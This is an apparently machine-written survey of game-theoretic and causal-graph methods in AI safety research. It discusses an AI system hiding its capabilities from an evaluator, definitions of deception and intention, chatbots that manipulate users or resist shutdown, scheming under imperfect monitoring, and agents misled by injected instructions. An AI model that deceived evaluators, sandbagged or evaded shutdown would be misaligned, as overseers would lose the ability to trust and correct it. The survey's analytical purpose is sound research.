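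In one of their examples, two baseball managers, Alice and Bob, each make a decision. Alice decides whether her runner should try to steal a base, and Bob decides whether to call a pitch-out, which makes it easier to catch the runner but is wasted if the runner stays put. Bob knows that the runner is slow, but thinks there is a probability of 0.8 that Alice believes the runner is fast. The network represents this with two blocks that have the same graph, one with a slow runner and one with a fast runner, and Bob assigns a probability of 0.8 to Alice using the second block.

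When Alice's team is ahead, the payoffs in the paper give her these averages. Bob's are the same with the opposite sign.

| Alice's choice | Bob calls a pitch-out | Bob does not |
|---|---|---|
| Steal with a slow runner | −26 | −4 |
| Steal with a fast runner | 42 | 72 |
| Stay put | 10 | 0 |

Alice should steal if she thinks the runner is fast and stay put if she thinks the runner is slow. Bob therefore expects 0.8 × 26 − 0.2 × 10 = 18.8 with a pitch-out and 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 without one, so he calls it. But Alice knows that the runner is slow. Her runner stays put, and Bob loses 10 because he was wrong about her beliefs. (Gal and Pfeffer report that Bob does not call a pitch-out, which doesn't fit the payoffs they print.)

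One can solve a network by converting it into a single large MAID and applying the usual algorithms. Everything that happens after a decision gets one copy per agent, because agents may expect different choices and therefore different consequences. Additional chance nodes represent what each agent expects the others to do and connect the blocks. The MAID's size is at most the size of one block times the number of blocks times the number of agents.

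An equilibrium of a network contains two strategies for each decision. The best response is what the agent should do given its beliefs, and the "actually played" strategy is what it will do. The two differ if the agent might decide using a block other than the one that represents its beliefs. For example, a manager who fears he will give in to public pressure later in the game can take this into account in his first decision.

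Gal and Pfeffer tested the approach on rock-paper-scissors. A player who picks each move a third of the time breaks even on average against any opponent but cannot exploit a predictable one. Their program predicts the opponent's next move from both players' past moves, but also allows for the possibility that the opponent is making the same prediction and choosing a move to beat the program's response. If the past moves suggest that the opponent will play rock, the program should play paper. An opponent who expects this will play scissors, so the program should play rock, and an opponent who expects that will play paper. These cases cover all three of the opponent's possible moves, so the program needs no deeper level of reasoning. It learns during the match which level fits its opponent.

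Gal and Pfeffer's program beat each of the leading programs from an earlier tournament over 10 matches of 3,000 rounds. However, they had limited these opponents to using the last 100 rounds of play, although their own program used only the last four. They had also stopped the tournament winner from returning to random play when it was losing. The experiment shows that modelling an opponent's reasoning can help a program win, but not that this program would have won the original tournament.

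### Searching for reasons without solving the game

A network still has to be solved for an equilibrium, which can take a great deal of computation without a common prior, partly because beliefs about beliefs may continue forever. The game may also have many equilibria, with no principled way to choose between them. Antos and Pfeffer (2011) look for reasoning patterns in Bayesian games instead. They also represent a game as a set of blocks, each with a model of the world and a set of beliefs. Arrows show how the blocks depend on one another through these beliefs. The graph of blocks can be fully or only sparsely connected, depending on whether there is a common prior.

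The search finds paths through which an agent's choice could benefit the agent, without computing any strategies. In the intelligence agency example, a loyal member who discovers that somebody has falsified a piece of information can use these paths to see which colleagues could have gained from falsifying it.

If the payoffs are known, one can also calculate how much a suspect would gain from each falsehood. The patterns shorten this calculation too, because it needs to cover only the variables the suspect has a reason to falsify.

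### Beliefs about beliefs

Foxabbott and colleagues put the agents' beliefs into the definition of the game. An incomplete-information MAID (II-MAID) consists of a set of agents, a set of "subjective MAIDs" and a specification of which subjective MAID is correct. Each subjective MAID S contains

- an ordinary MAID, and
- for each agent i, a probability Pᵢ(S′ | S) for every subjective MAID S′ in the set, which is how likely i thinks S′ is when S is correct.

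Agents must also know their own beliefs. In each subjective MAID S, agent i therefore assigns probability 1 to the set of subjective MAIDs in which i has the same beliefs as in S.

The evaluation needs only two subjective MAIDs:

| | What the evaluator sees | What the evaluator wants | Evaluator is certain of | AI system is certain of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S₁ (correct) | Report and capabilities | Honesty | S₁ | S₂ |
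| S₂ | Report only | Low capabilities | S₂ | S₂ |

These two rows determine the whole infinite hierarchy of beliefs. For example, in S₁ the evaluator is certain of S₁, where the system is certain of S₂, where the evaluator is certain of S₂. So in S₁, the evaluator thinks the system thinks the evaluator believes the game is S₂. An ordinary MAID is the special case in which every agent is certain of the correct game.

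The table also shows why there is no common prior. A common prior p would have to satisfy

p(S′) = Σ p(S) × Pᵢ(S′ | S)

for every agent i and every S′, where the sum runs over all subjective MAIDs S. The AI system gives S₁ a probability of 0 in both rows, so p(S₁) must be 0. The prior would then exclude the real game from the start, and no updating could lead the evaluator to believe in it.

Foxabbott and colleagues prove that II-MAIDs can represent the same situations as game trees with incomplete information and no common prior, starting from the point where each agent knows its own beliefs. The conversion turns each MAID in the II-MAID into a tree and copies the beliefs across. An information set can include points in different trees, because an agent may not know which game it is in. If an agent has the same observations and available actions at two points, it must behave the same way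 at both. Policies in the two forms correspond, and corresponding policies give each agent the same expected utility, calculated from its own beliefs, so the Nash equilibria correspond too.

Foxabbott and colleagues say that networks of influence diagrams differ from II-MAIDs by assuming a common prior, but Gal and Pfeffer explicitly drop this assumption in the runner example. A clearer difference is that a network can be converted into one MAID, to which all the usual graph tests apply. An II-MAID has no overall graph, so the tests apply to each subjective MAID but not to the beliefs that connect them.

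### Why equilibrium is a weaker guide

If an II-MAID contains finitely many subjective MAIDs, all variables have finitely many values and every agent has perfect recall, then it has a Nash equilibrium in policies that randomise separately at each decision. This equilibrium requires each agent's policy to be optimal according to that agent's own beliefs, but it doesn't require agents to expect each other to behave rationally.

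A policy in an II-MAID must specify what the agent would do in every game in the set, including games the agent considers impossible. The evaluator is certain of S₁, so any rule for S₂ is optimal for her, even tossing a coin. If she tosses a coin in S₂, the AI system expects a utility of 0 whatever it reports, so lying about high capabilities is a best response. These policies form a Nash equilibrium, but the system has no good reason to expect a coin toss, because it believes that the evaluator is playing S₂ and would gain by choosing well.

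Since the system is indifferent between all its reports, telling the truth is also a best response, and so is always claiming high capabilities. Every possible rule for the system is part of some Nash equilibrium, so we can't use the concept to predict what the system will report.

A Bayesian equilibrium is stricter because it requires best responses in every state of the world. Foxabbott and colleagues prove that one exists for finite trees with perfect recall, but they do not extend the concept to II-MAIDs, which describe the game only after the agents' beliefs are fixed. Requiring a Bayesian equilibrium would rule out the coin toss but would not determine what the system reports. If the evaluator would deploy every system in S₂, the AI system could just as well always report high capabilities as always report low ones.

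Foxabbott and colleagues instead propose the recursive best response, which requires a hierarchy of beliefs that ends. At depth 0, an agent thinks that all the others follow fixed rules, so it faces a single-agent decision problem. At each higher depth, it has beliefs about agents that reason at lower depths. One solves the deepest problems first, replaces those agents' beliefs with their best policies and works upwards. For the evaluation, they use a hierarchy of depth 3 and assume that the AI system believes the evaluator expects truthful reports:

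1. In the system's version of the game, an evaluator who trusts the report expects 1 from deploying a system that reports low capabilities and −5 from deploying one that reports high capabilities. She deploys only the first.
2. The system's best response is always to report low capabilities.
3. The real evaluator anticipates this, sees the true capabilities and deploys the system only if its report is true.

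This is the outcome described at the start, in which the system hides high capabilities and the evaluator catches it. Both would be better off if the system knew what the evaluator could see and what she wanted.

The method gives a definite answer here because the modeller has chosen what happens at the bottom of the hierarchy. If the system instead thought that the evaluator expected random reports, it would expect her to deploy it after either report, for an average of 0.4, and would have no reason to lie. Foxabbott and colleagues suggest that truthfulness may be the default expectation, but the method does not require it.

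They also say that their solution respects common knowledge of rationality. This can be true only in a limited sense, since in their example the system may believe that the evaluator does not see it as maximising utility at all. The method needs agents to be "open-minded", meaning that for every observation they might make, they give some probability to a game in which it could occur. Otherwise, an agent could see something it had ruled out and have no beliefs on which to base its response.

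One would have to find out what a real AI system believes before using any of these models on it. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt) represents an AI system's beliefs as a subjective causal model and studies how far one can predict its choices in new environments. It defines a system as "weakly predictable" in a new situation if at least one action is provably suboptimal there, so an observer of such a system may be able to rule out only one action.

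## Deception, oversight and shutdown as games

Anyone who supervises an AI system has to rely partly on what the system reports. A made-up game shows how this can fail. An AI system does a piece of work, sees whether it is good or bad, and reports either "good" or "bad", truthfully or not. A person reads the report and approves or rejects the work without being able to check it first. The work is good half the time. The table shows the person's payoffs and two ways of rewarding the AI.

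| | Person | AI, paid for approval alone | AI, with a penalty of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person approves good work | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Person approves bad work | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| Person rejects the work | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the AI is rewarded for approval alone. If one of the two reports made approval more likely, the AI would always send that report. Half of the work would still be bad, so approving work with that report would give the person ½ × 1 − ½ × 2 = −0.5 on average. In every equilibrium, the person therefore rejects everything and both get 0.

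If the AI also loses 2 when bad work is approved, both it and the person do best when only good work is approved. There is then an equilibrium in which the AI reports honestly and the person believes it, which is worth 0.5 to each. It is still an equilibrium for the person to ignore the reports and reject everything.

This game has the same graph as the one in which a seller tells a buyer whether a used car is sound. If agents respond only to what matters to them, a reward for approval alone, however large, gives the AI no reason to care what it reports. A penalty that depends on quality, like the fine for selling faulty cars, adds an arrow from quality to the AI's payoff. This creates the signalling pattern, which makes honest reporting possible.

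Whether it happens depends on the numbers. A penalty of 0.5 produces the same graph as a penalty of 2, but the AI would still gain 0.5 from approved bad work and would call everything good. The same happens if the penalty is 2 but people discover only 40% of the bad work they have approved, since the expected penalty is then 0.8. The share of good work matters too. If three quarters of the work were good, the person would earn 0.25 on average by approving everything and could do so whatever the AI said.

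### What counts as deception

An AI that calls bad work good is not necessarily deceiving anyone. The causal account of deception comes from *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, a 2023 paper by Ward, Toni, Belardinelli and Everitt. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate its definition. An agent S deceives an agent T about a statement if

- S intentionally causes T's decision,
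- T believes the statement and it is false, and
- S does not believe the statement.

Belief is defined here by behaviour. An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed that the statement is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the statement is false.

Sahbane and colleagues illustrate this with a war game. An army is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It knows its strength and either defends or retreats. An enemy sees this choice, but not the army's strength, and decides whether to attack. The enemy gets 1 for attacking a weak army or sparing a strong one, and 0 otherwise. The army gets 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak, plus 2 if the enemy doesn't attack.

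In equilibrium, the army always defends, and the enemy attacks only if the army retreats. A weak army gets 2 by defending and would get 1 by retreating. The enemy believes that a weak army is strong, because the enemy holds back as it would from a strong army and would have attacked if it had observed the weakness. The weak army defends in order to make the enemy hold back, since it would retreat and get 3 if the enemy were certain to hold back anyway.

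The army also has to lack the belief that it is strong. (Sahbane and colleagues write that it does not believe it is weak, which must be a slip.) It defends whether it is strong or weak, so by the behavioural test it holds neither belief. Lacking the belief is enough for the definition, so the definition also covers agents that say things without regard for whether they are true. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) adapts the definition to algorithms and adds the condition that the algorithm would have behaved differently if the statement had been true. Under that condition the army does not deceive anyone, because it would also have defended if it had been strong.

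In the report game where the AI is rewarded only for approval, it cannot deceive the person about bad work. If the person rejects everything, they do not believe that the work is good. If three quarters of the work is good and the person approves everything, they falsely believe that the bad work is good, but the AI does not cause that belief because its report has no effect on the approval. The AI system that lied about its capabilities to an evaluator who could see them didn't deceive her either.

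Deception requires a target that has good reason to respond to what it sees. Suppose one AI system in ten escapes the penalty for bad work, and the person cannot tell which. Believing good reports still gives the person an average payoff of ½ × 1 − 0.05 × 2 = 0.4, so a system that escapes the penalty can deceive the person whenever its work is bad.

### Acting in order to cause something

The definition of deception depends on what it means to cause something intentionally. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea for an agent with one decision. The agent intends an outcome if some other choice would have been at least as good for it, had that choice been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome.

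In one example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Suppose the garage is worth 4 to him and the insurance pays 10, so he gains 6 by starting the fire. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would gain 10 instead of 6 by not starting the fire, so he intends to collect the insurance. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still gain 6 by starting the fire and nothing by not starting it, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car, even if he knows the fire will destroy it.

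Formally, the agent follows a policy π, and there must be an alternative π′ and a set of outcomes Y for which

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with Y as it would be under π]

Y must also be minimal, meaning that the inequality fails if anything is removed from Y. An agent can still have several reasons for one action. Suppose a donation costs 4 and brings the donor three benefits worth 3 each, so the donor gains 5. If one benefit were guaranteed even without donating, keeping the money would be worth only 3, which is less than 5. If two were guaranteed, it would be worth 6, which is more. Any two of the benefits therefore form a minimal set, and since each benefit belongs to such a set, the donor intends all three. The donor also receives the charity's newsletter but doesn't value it, so it isn't in any minimal set and the donor doesn't intend it.

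Under the definition, whether an outcome is intended also depends on the circumstances. If a user falls asleep with a video app running, the program that recommends videos doesn't intend the resulting watch time, because that watch time would have occurred whatever the program recommended.

An agent's intentions depend on its own model of the world. In an example that Ward and colleagues take from philosophy, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis didn't intend to kill the pedestrian, because in his model the pedestrian and his uncle were different people.

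The graphical test for whether an agent can intend an outcome is the same as the test for an instrumental control incentive, and Ward and colleagues prove that it is sound and complete. The two concepts still differ, because intention concerns the agent's reasons for choosing its actual policy, which need not be optimal.

Deception therefore requires a path from the deceiver's decision through the target's decision to the deceiver's utility. It also requires that the target cannot observe the truth directly, since by the definition of belief an agent is never wrong about what it observes. Both versions of the report game meet these conditions, as does any game with an honest adviser who cares what the listener does. So the graph can rule out deception but cannot distinguish it from good advice.

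### Testing for intentions

An outside observer rarely knows what model an AI system uses. Ward and colleagues therefore also define intention by behaviour. Under this definition, an agent intends an outcome if it would act differently were that outcome guaranteed. They prove that this agrees with the first definition if the agent would choose optimally after any such guarantee and abandons a policy only for a strictly better one.

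They apply the test to programs that other researchers had trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin. One program was trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin directly in front of this program, it still ran to the end, so the coin was not its reason for going there. Another program, trained with coins in many places, did change its route, so it intended to get the coin.

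Ward and colleagues also try the test on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. When told to make the user say "banana", GPT-4 hints at a long yellow fruit. It stops hinting if the user has already mentioned a banana, but continues if the user has mentioned an apple. Under the test, GPT-4 therefore intends the user to say "banana" but does not intend the user to say "apple".

Another trial shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translates French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refuses if the user adds that they already know how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 translated the text to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the text was about until the user named C-4, in which case it resembles Louis and had no such intention. Or the word "C-4" may have made it give more weight to avoiding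 harm and less to being helpful, in which case teaching the user may have been intentional. Under either explanation, the added sentence changed GPT-4's information or goals, when it was supposed to change only the outcome. Any test that guarantees an outcome by telling a language model about it can have this problem.

### Whether deception requires intention

*AI Deception* (2025) offers a definition that does not require intention, under which a signal is deceptive if it systematically produces false beliefs that lead the receiver to act in the sender's favour. This definition and the causal one can give different results for an army that defends out of habit and would do so even if no enemy could attack. The army does not intend to keep the enemy away, so by the causal account it deceives nobody, but its habit may still mislead the enemy to the army's advantage. *AI Deception* presents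 its definition as a complement to intention-based definitions because it makes deception easier to detect in experiments. For a supervisor who wants to know whether reports are reliable, the effect may be all that matters. Intention matters more for predicting what the system will do if the supervisor changes the rules, since an army that defends out of habit will not adapt.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) raises a different objection, that an objective can organise a model's behaviour without being the model's own. If a model's instructions contain an objective, they are enough to explain the deception that follows. None of the experimental designs tested in the paper could show that a deceptive objective had emerged from the model itself. The example of GPT-4 and the banana can't show this either, because the prompt supplied the goal. This limits what such experiments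 show about the agency of language models, but it doesn't make a deceptive report any safer to believe.

### Objectives that ignore some paths

Designers can remove an incentive to influence a variable with a path-specific objective, like the one that rewarded a recommender only for the clicks it would get if users' opinions stayed the same. In general, such an objective gives each action a the score

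U if the agent does a, but Z is as it would have been under a default action

where Z is the variable to protect. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, recommend this for what they call "delicate" variables, such as a person's political beliefs. These are easy to manipulate, and it is hard to say which values of them an agent should get a reward for.

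In one example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. With a path-specific objective, the agent scores its plans as if the person were still in the way, so pushing gains nothing and it takes the long way. The agent can still respond to where the person is, so if the person falls into the river for some other reason, it takes the short way.

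Sahbane and colleagues use this method to prevent deception. During training, they remove the path from the army's action to the enemy's decision. The army's action then affects only the part of its payoff that rewards a suitable action with 1, so a weak army retreats. With the enemy's rule unchanged, the army's average payoff falls from 2.9 to 2.8, and the enemy's rises from 0.9 to 1.

Removing an adviser's incentive to deceive can also remove its incentive to inform, as the other game shows. An adviser knows a number from 0 to 2 and sends a message to a bettor, who has to guess it. The adviser usually gains when the bettor guesses correctly, but one time in ten it gains more from a particular wrong guess. Suppose a correct guess is worth 1 to the adviser and that wrong guess is worth 2. An adviser that lies whenever it gains by lying gets 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1 on average, and an honest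 adviser gets 1. Removing the path to the bettor's guess leaves the adviser with no reason to send any particular message. The bettor is then right only a third of the time, and the adviser's average falls to 0.4.

The report game has the same problem. Removing the path from the report to the approval would leave the AI with no reason to lie, but also no reason to tell the truth, even if it faces the penalty for bad work.

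As an alternative, Sahbane and colleagues propose shielding. Their algorithm starts with a policy known to be safe and looks for better ones. It checks each candidate in every possible situation and accepts only those that never meet the definition of deception. In the betting game, this finds the best honest policy. But both games have a single round and a fixed policy for the target. Checking every situation would be impractical in a large game, and the method needs a safe policy to start from.

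Path-specific objectives have other drawbacks even where no communication is involved. Side effects remain, as with the recommender that still polarised its users. The method is therefore safe only if the variable is what Farquhar and colleagues call "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. They tested the method on simulated users who become more interested in whatever articles they see. It slowed the change in users' preferences, with about the same accuracy and less than 15% more training time. However, preferences changed somewhat even when a program recommended articles at random.

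The designers also have to draw the right graph, choose a default action and decide which variables are delicate. This last decision is partly a moral one. Experiments alone cannot establish the scores for effects that extend over more than one time step, because these scores combine the results of two actions that nobody can take at once. Designers need a simulator or further assumptions.

### Shutting a system down

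A supervisor may want to switch an AI system off altogether, and a system that gains by continuing has an incentive to prevent this. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, represent the problem with diagrams that contain the path

first decision → person's request → second decision → shutdown → person's utility

The AI's first decision can influence whether the person asks for a shutdown, and its second determines how it responds. Carey's thesis calls these diagrams "shutdown games", although only the AI makes decisions and the person is a chance node with fixed behaviour.

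Their example is a chatbot that benefits from keeping people talking. It can manipulate users so that they don't ask it to stop, or open a new window when they do. Suppose half of the users gain 1 if the conversation continues, the other half lose 2, and a shutdown is worth 0. Carey and Everitt define three conditions:

- Obedience: the AI shuts down whenever the person asks, or P(shutdown | do(request)) = 1.
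- Vigilance: the person asks for a shutdown whenever, given what they can observe, they would be worse off on average without one.
- Caution: if the AI were shut down, the person's expected utility would be at least 0, the neutral level.

Together, these conditions guarantee that the person's expected utility is not negative. If the person asks for a shutdown, the obedient AI shuts down. If they don't ask, continuing must be at least as good for them on average as a shutdown, because they are vigilant. So the person does at least as well on average as if the AI always shut down, and caution ensures that always shutting down is worth at least 0 to them.

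If the chatbot meets all three conditions and users ask for a shutdown only when they need one, the average user gets 0.5. Dropping any one condition can make the average negative:

- A disobedient chatbot continues with everyone, so the average user gets ½ × 1 − ½ × 2 = −0.5.
- A chatbot that tricks users into not asking for a shutdown produces the same result.
- A chatbot without caution can arrange for a shutdown to delete the user's files, at a cost of 3. Even vigilant users who lose 2 by continuing then won't ask it to stop, so the average is again −0.5.

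The guarantee concerns the average outcome and does not rule out harm in a particular case. It also leaves some kinds of manipulation possible. Carey and Everitt give the example of an AI that cures cancer but also manipulates people into giving it more computing power. A vigilant person would let it continue if the benefits outweighed the harm.

Obedience has to cover even requests that a person never makes, because people can change their minds. A chatbot could manipulate users into asking for the opposite of what is good for them and then do the opposite of what they ask. Carey and Everitt call such a chatbot "shutdown aligned" because it always shuts down when it should. But if a user comes to care about being obeyed, it will fail them every time. Carey and Everitt prove that an AI is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it leaves people at least as well off as a shutdown would,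 after any change in their values and behaviour that does not make them less vigilant.

Several methods aim to make AI systems accept shutdown. Utility indifference compensates the AI for being shut down, so that it has no reason to seek or avoid the shutdown request. However, the AI plans its first decision as if no request will come, so it has no reason to keep the off switch working and may create other programs that continue after it has stopped. Causal indifference instead has the AI prepare both for a request and for no request, while ignoring its influence on which occurs. This is a path-specific objective that blocks the path from the first decision to the request. It gives the AI a reason to keep the off switch working, but no reason to tell the person what they need to know to be vigilant.

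Carey and Everitt's own algorithm maximises a reward subject to the three conditions, and it returns a policy that meets them whenever one exists. But vigilance and caution are defined in terms of the person's true utility. If designers knew that utility, they could build an AI that maximises it and would have much less need for an off switch. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as having other AI systems debate a plan in front of the person, or favouring actions with small or reversible effects. It is not yet known whether these approximations are close enough.

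### Drawing safety proposals as diagrams

Many proposals for safe AI change who makes which decisions, or what an AI system's reward depends on. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) draws the main proposals of the time as graphs to show these differences. Three of the diagrams contain several agents.

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a person and an AI act in the same environment and want the same rewards, but only the person knows what the rewards are, so the AI has to infer them from what the person does. In reward modelling, a related proposal, the person's feedback trains a model that calculates the AI's reward. The feedback is a chance node that affects the reward, whereas in the cooperative version the person is a second agent whose actions affect the environment. Carey and Everitt find that an AI in the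 cooperative version may still ignore instructions to shut down, for instance if it starts with wrong assumptions about the person's values.

In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, and the one that convinces the user gets the reward. As with the AI that is rewarded only for approval, each system's reward depends only on the user's judgement, so neither has a direct incentive to be truthful. But each has an opponent that gains by exposing its false claims. How well debate works depends on how well the user judges arguments, which the graph doesn't show. Everitt and colleagues note that the winning answer may be wrong.

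The third diagram represents a collection of AI services. Each service has its own task and reward, and one service's output can be another's input. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the collection as a whole does not fit naturally into a framework built around agents.

The diagrams can also show how a proposal removes an incentive. A system that predicts share prices could announce that a company will soon be worthless, and the announcement could bankrupt the company and make the prediction correct. A "counterfactual oracle" is instead rewarded for how accurate its answer would have been if nobody had read it. This removes the path from its answer through the real share price to its reward, and with it the incentive to influence the price.

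Some safety methods do not show up in a graph. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) reports that indifference methods were much harder to represent than expected, and proposes two diagrams for one agent. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) gives a diagram of an agent with an added safety layer. The same diagram also fits the agent without that layer, so a test that uses only the diagram would find the same possible incentives in both.

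## Whether the analysis holds for real AI systems

Every game so far came with a graph, and nearly all the agents pursued the payoffs in that graph. Anyone who analyses a real AI system has to assume that a particular graph describes it and that its agents pursue the payoffs in that graph, and often also that the agents have reached an equilibrium. Even then the result may not be informative, because a positive graph test means only that some choice of payoffs and probabilities for the graph would produce the incentive.

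### Finding agents by experiment

Modellers usually draw a graph from their own understanding of a system, which may be wrong. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) shows how experiments could provide the graph instead. It defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A company that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if customers reacted differently. A rock that blocks a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

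A thermostat is a borderline case of an agent. It would not adapt if somebody changed the heater to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. The thermostat together with its design process therefore counts as an agent. Similarly, most systems that learn by trial and error stop adapting when training ends, but training in a different environment would have produced different behaviour. For these systems, an incentive in the graph describes what training tends to produce, and the finished program need not reason about it. The distinction is less clear for language models, because they may act differently as soon as a prompt mentions a change.

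The main example in the paper is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, and one time in four it slips the other way. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9. Going right therefore gets the mouse the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3. An experimenter can work out the graph as follows:

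1. Change how one variable works, give the mouse many trials to learn, and see whether its behaviour changes. If the cheese is usually on the left, or if the mouse slips three times in four, it learns to go left.
2. Make the mouse's position independent of its choice. The mouse then stops responding to either change, so it must have been responding for the sake of the consequences. Its choice is a decision.
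3. Make finding the cheese independent of position. The mouse then stops responding to how slippery the floor is. Position mattered only as a way to the cheese, so position is a chance node and the cheese is the utility.

The experiments identify the arrows between rules in a mechanised graph, and an algorithm then converts that graph into a game graph. Kenton and colleagues prove that the game graph is correct, but only if every agent plays a best response in every situation, including after each experimental change. The experiments therefore cannot confirm the game graph without assuming that the agents are rational.

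The basic procedure also takes a lot of work. The hiring game has five variables and five rules or tables, so there are 90 ordered pairs of nodes to test, and each pair must be tested with the other eight nodes held at every combination of values. Kenton and colleagues expect the method to be most useful where experiments are easy to run, as in software simulations. They work out their own examples by reasoning about systems whose structure they already know.

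### How a graph can still mislead

The result depends on which variables the modeller includes. If the modeller leaves out the cheese, the mouse's position becomes the utility instead, and the mouse seems to like the right-hand square for its own sake. The procedure also distinguishes agents by their goals, so it merges a person and a robot into a single agent when they share one utility node, as in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

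Modellers can also be wrong about which agents can communicate. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages, so a graph of the intended set-up would have lacked some information edges.

A graph can mislead even if it has all the right arrows. Everitt and colleagues proposed rewarding a recommender for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, so that it gains nothing by changing the user's real opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that whether this works depends on where the predictions come from. Suppose the recommender in the earlier example guesses the user's opinions correctly 70% of the time. If the predictions come from records of real users, they include the extra clicks from polarised users, and partisan posts score 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 1 = 5.9. A mixture scores 4, so the system shows partisan posts. Without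 those extra clicks, partisan posts would score only 3.8, and the system would show the mixture.

The system's policy therefore depends on how posts change people's opinions, although no path in the graph leads from the posts through those opinions to the reward. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, the system influences opinions in a goal-directed way. If the predictions came from some other source, the same graph would be correct, but the system would have no such aim. Kenton and colleagues conclude that graphical incentive analysis is reliable only if nothing except the agents' decision rules adapts to changes elsewhere. This assumption is often reasonable for physical processes, but a reward that another program has learned from data violates it.

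### Asking the AI system for the graph

Carey suggests that a lack of causal knowledge is one reason so few experiments have used these incentive concepts. A path-specific objective can keep a recommender from manipulating its users only if designers know either how the system models the manipulation or how the users' preferences would develop without it. Most leading AI systems do not use causal models, and data about users can be expensive. The redesigned system may also perform worse than the original.

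A theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt implies that an agent must have learned the causal structure of its environment if it performs well under a wide enough range of changes to that environment. Designers might then be able to get the graph from the agent. Carey replies that real systems cope with only some changes, and that any causal knowledge they have may be spread over millions of parameters.

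A simpler approach is to ask the system to draw the graph. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025) have language-model agents build an influence diagram of each task before they start. The agent adds nodes and arrows by calling functions based on PyCID, and a program checks the diagram for cycles and disconnected parts. The agent consults the diagram before each action and can update it during the task. In one task, a user asks the agent to share the latest message on a phone, which contains a verification code. The agent's diagram includes a node for violating privacy, and the agent asks for the user's consent first. An agent with an ordinary safety prompt noted that it should not share sensitive information but still shared the message.

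Agents using the method with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, refused 80% of 35 risky phone tasks, 54 percentage points more than with the ordinary safety prompt. They refused 47% of 4,050 test cases involving harmful code, up from 31%, and 87% of 176 other harmful tasks, up 13 points. The method roughly tripled the cost of each action. It also lowered the completion rate on harmless phone tasks by up to 14 points, mainly because agents asked for consent before reading messages.

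Updating the diagram was important when risks appeared only during a task. Without updates, the refusal rate on the phone tasks was 37%. But an agent that is easy to mislead can also draw a misleading diagram. When the agents read text with malicious instructions hidden in it, two of the four models added incorrect nodes to the diagram.

Hahm and colleagues show that building and consulting a diagram can make an agent more careful, but they do not test any prediction from a game graph. Each task has only one decision-maker, and they neither apply graph tests for incentives nor measure whether the diagram's arrows are correct. They also instruct the model to include utility nodes for safety, with illegality and cybercrime as examples, so a plain list of risks might have worked just as well.

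### Whether agents pursue the payoffs in the graph

Behavioural economists have documented many ways people fail to maximise utility, and language models may well fail too. One defence of assuming utility maximisation comes from Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*. In economics, a principal-agent problem arises when someone (the principal) delegates work to an agent who has different goals and knows things the principal does not. Rauba and colleagues argue that this describes any system in which a person or an AI supervisor assigns tasks to other AI systems. Each of these systems sees information and produces reasoning that the supervisor does not see, and checking everything could take longer than doing the work. In simulated experiments, language models have also pursued goals that conflict with their users' goals.

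Economists divide such problems into hidden information and hidden action. An AI system that conceals its aims until after deployment is like a seller who hides a car's faults, and one that secretly works against its users afterwards is like an employee who shirks. Rauba and colleagues therefore see this behaviour, usually called "scheming" in AI safety, as a system's rational response to imperfect monitoring when its goals differ from its principal's.

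A gold mine example illustrates the standard remedy, which is to tie pay to results. The miner finds either $2,000 or $500 worth of gold, and hard work raises the probability of the larger find from one third to two thirds. The employer cannot observe effort. Under a fixed wage, the miner has no reason to work hard, so the employer sets the wage at zero and earns $1,000 on average. A $100 bonus for the larger find makes hard work worthwhile and raises the employer's average earnings to 2/3 × (2,000 − 100) + 1/3 × 500 ≈ $1,433.

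A game graph can also represent the bonus, which creates a path from effort through the gold to the miner's payoff, just as the penalty for approved bad work created a path from quality to the AI's payoff. So principal-agent theory adds to incentive analysis rather than replacing it, and it needs the same assumptions about what agents want. It mainly adds a large body of knowledge about how to choose the rules, including audits, reputation systems and contracts that lead agents to reveal what they know.

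Rauba and colleagues answer the objection to assuming rationality by calling the assumption a deliberate simplification. They say it suits language models better than people because developers train these models to optimise an objective. But a trained system need not pursue that objective, and Rauba and colleagues themselves cite evidence of goals that nobody gave the models. If such goals exist, modellers cannot simply copy the utility nodes from the training objective. It is also unclear what would serve as a bonus for an AI system.

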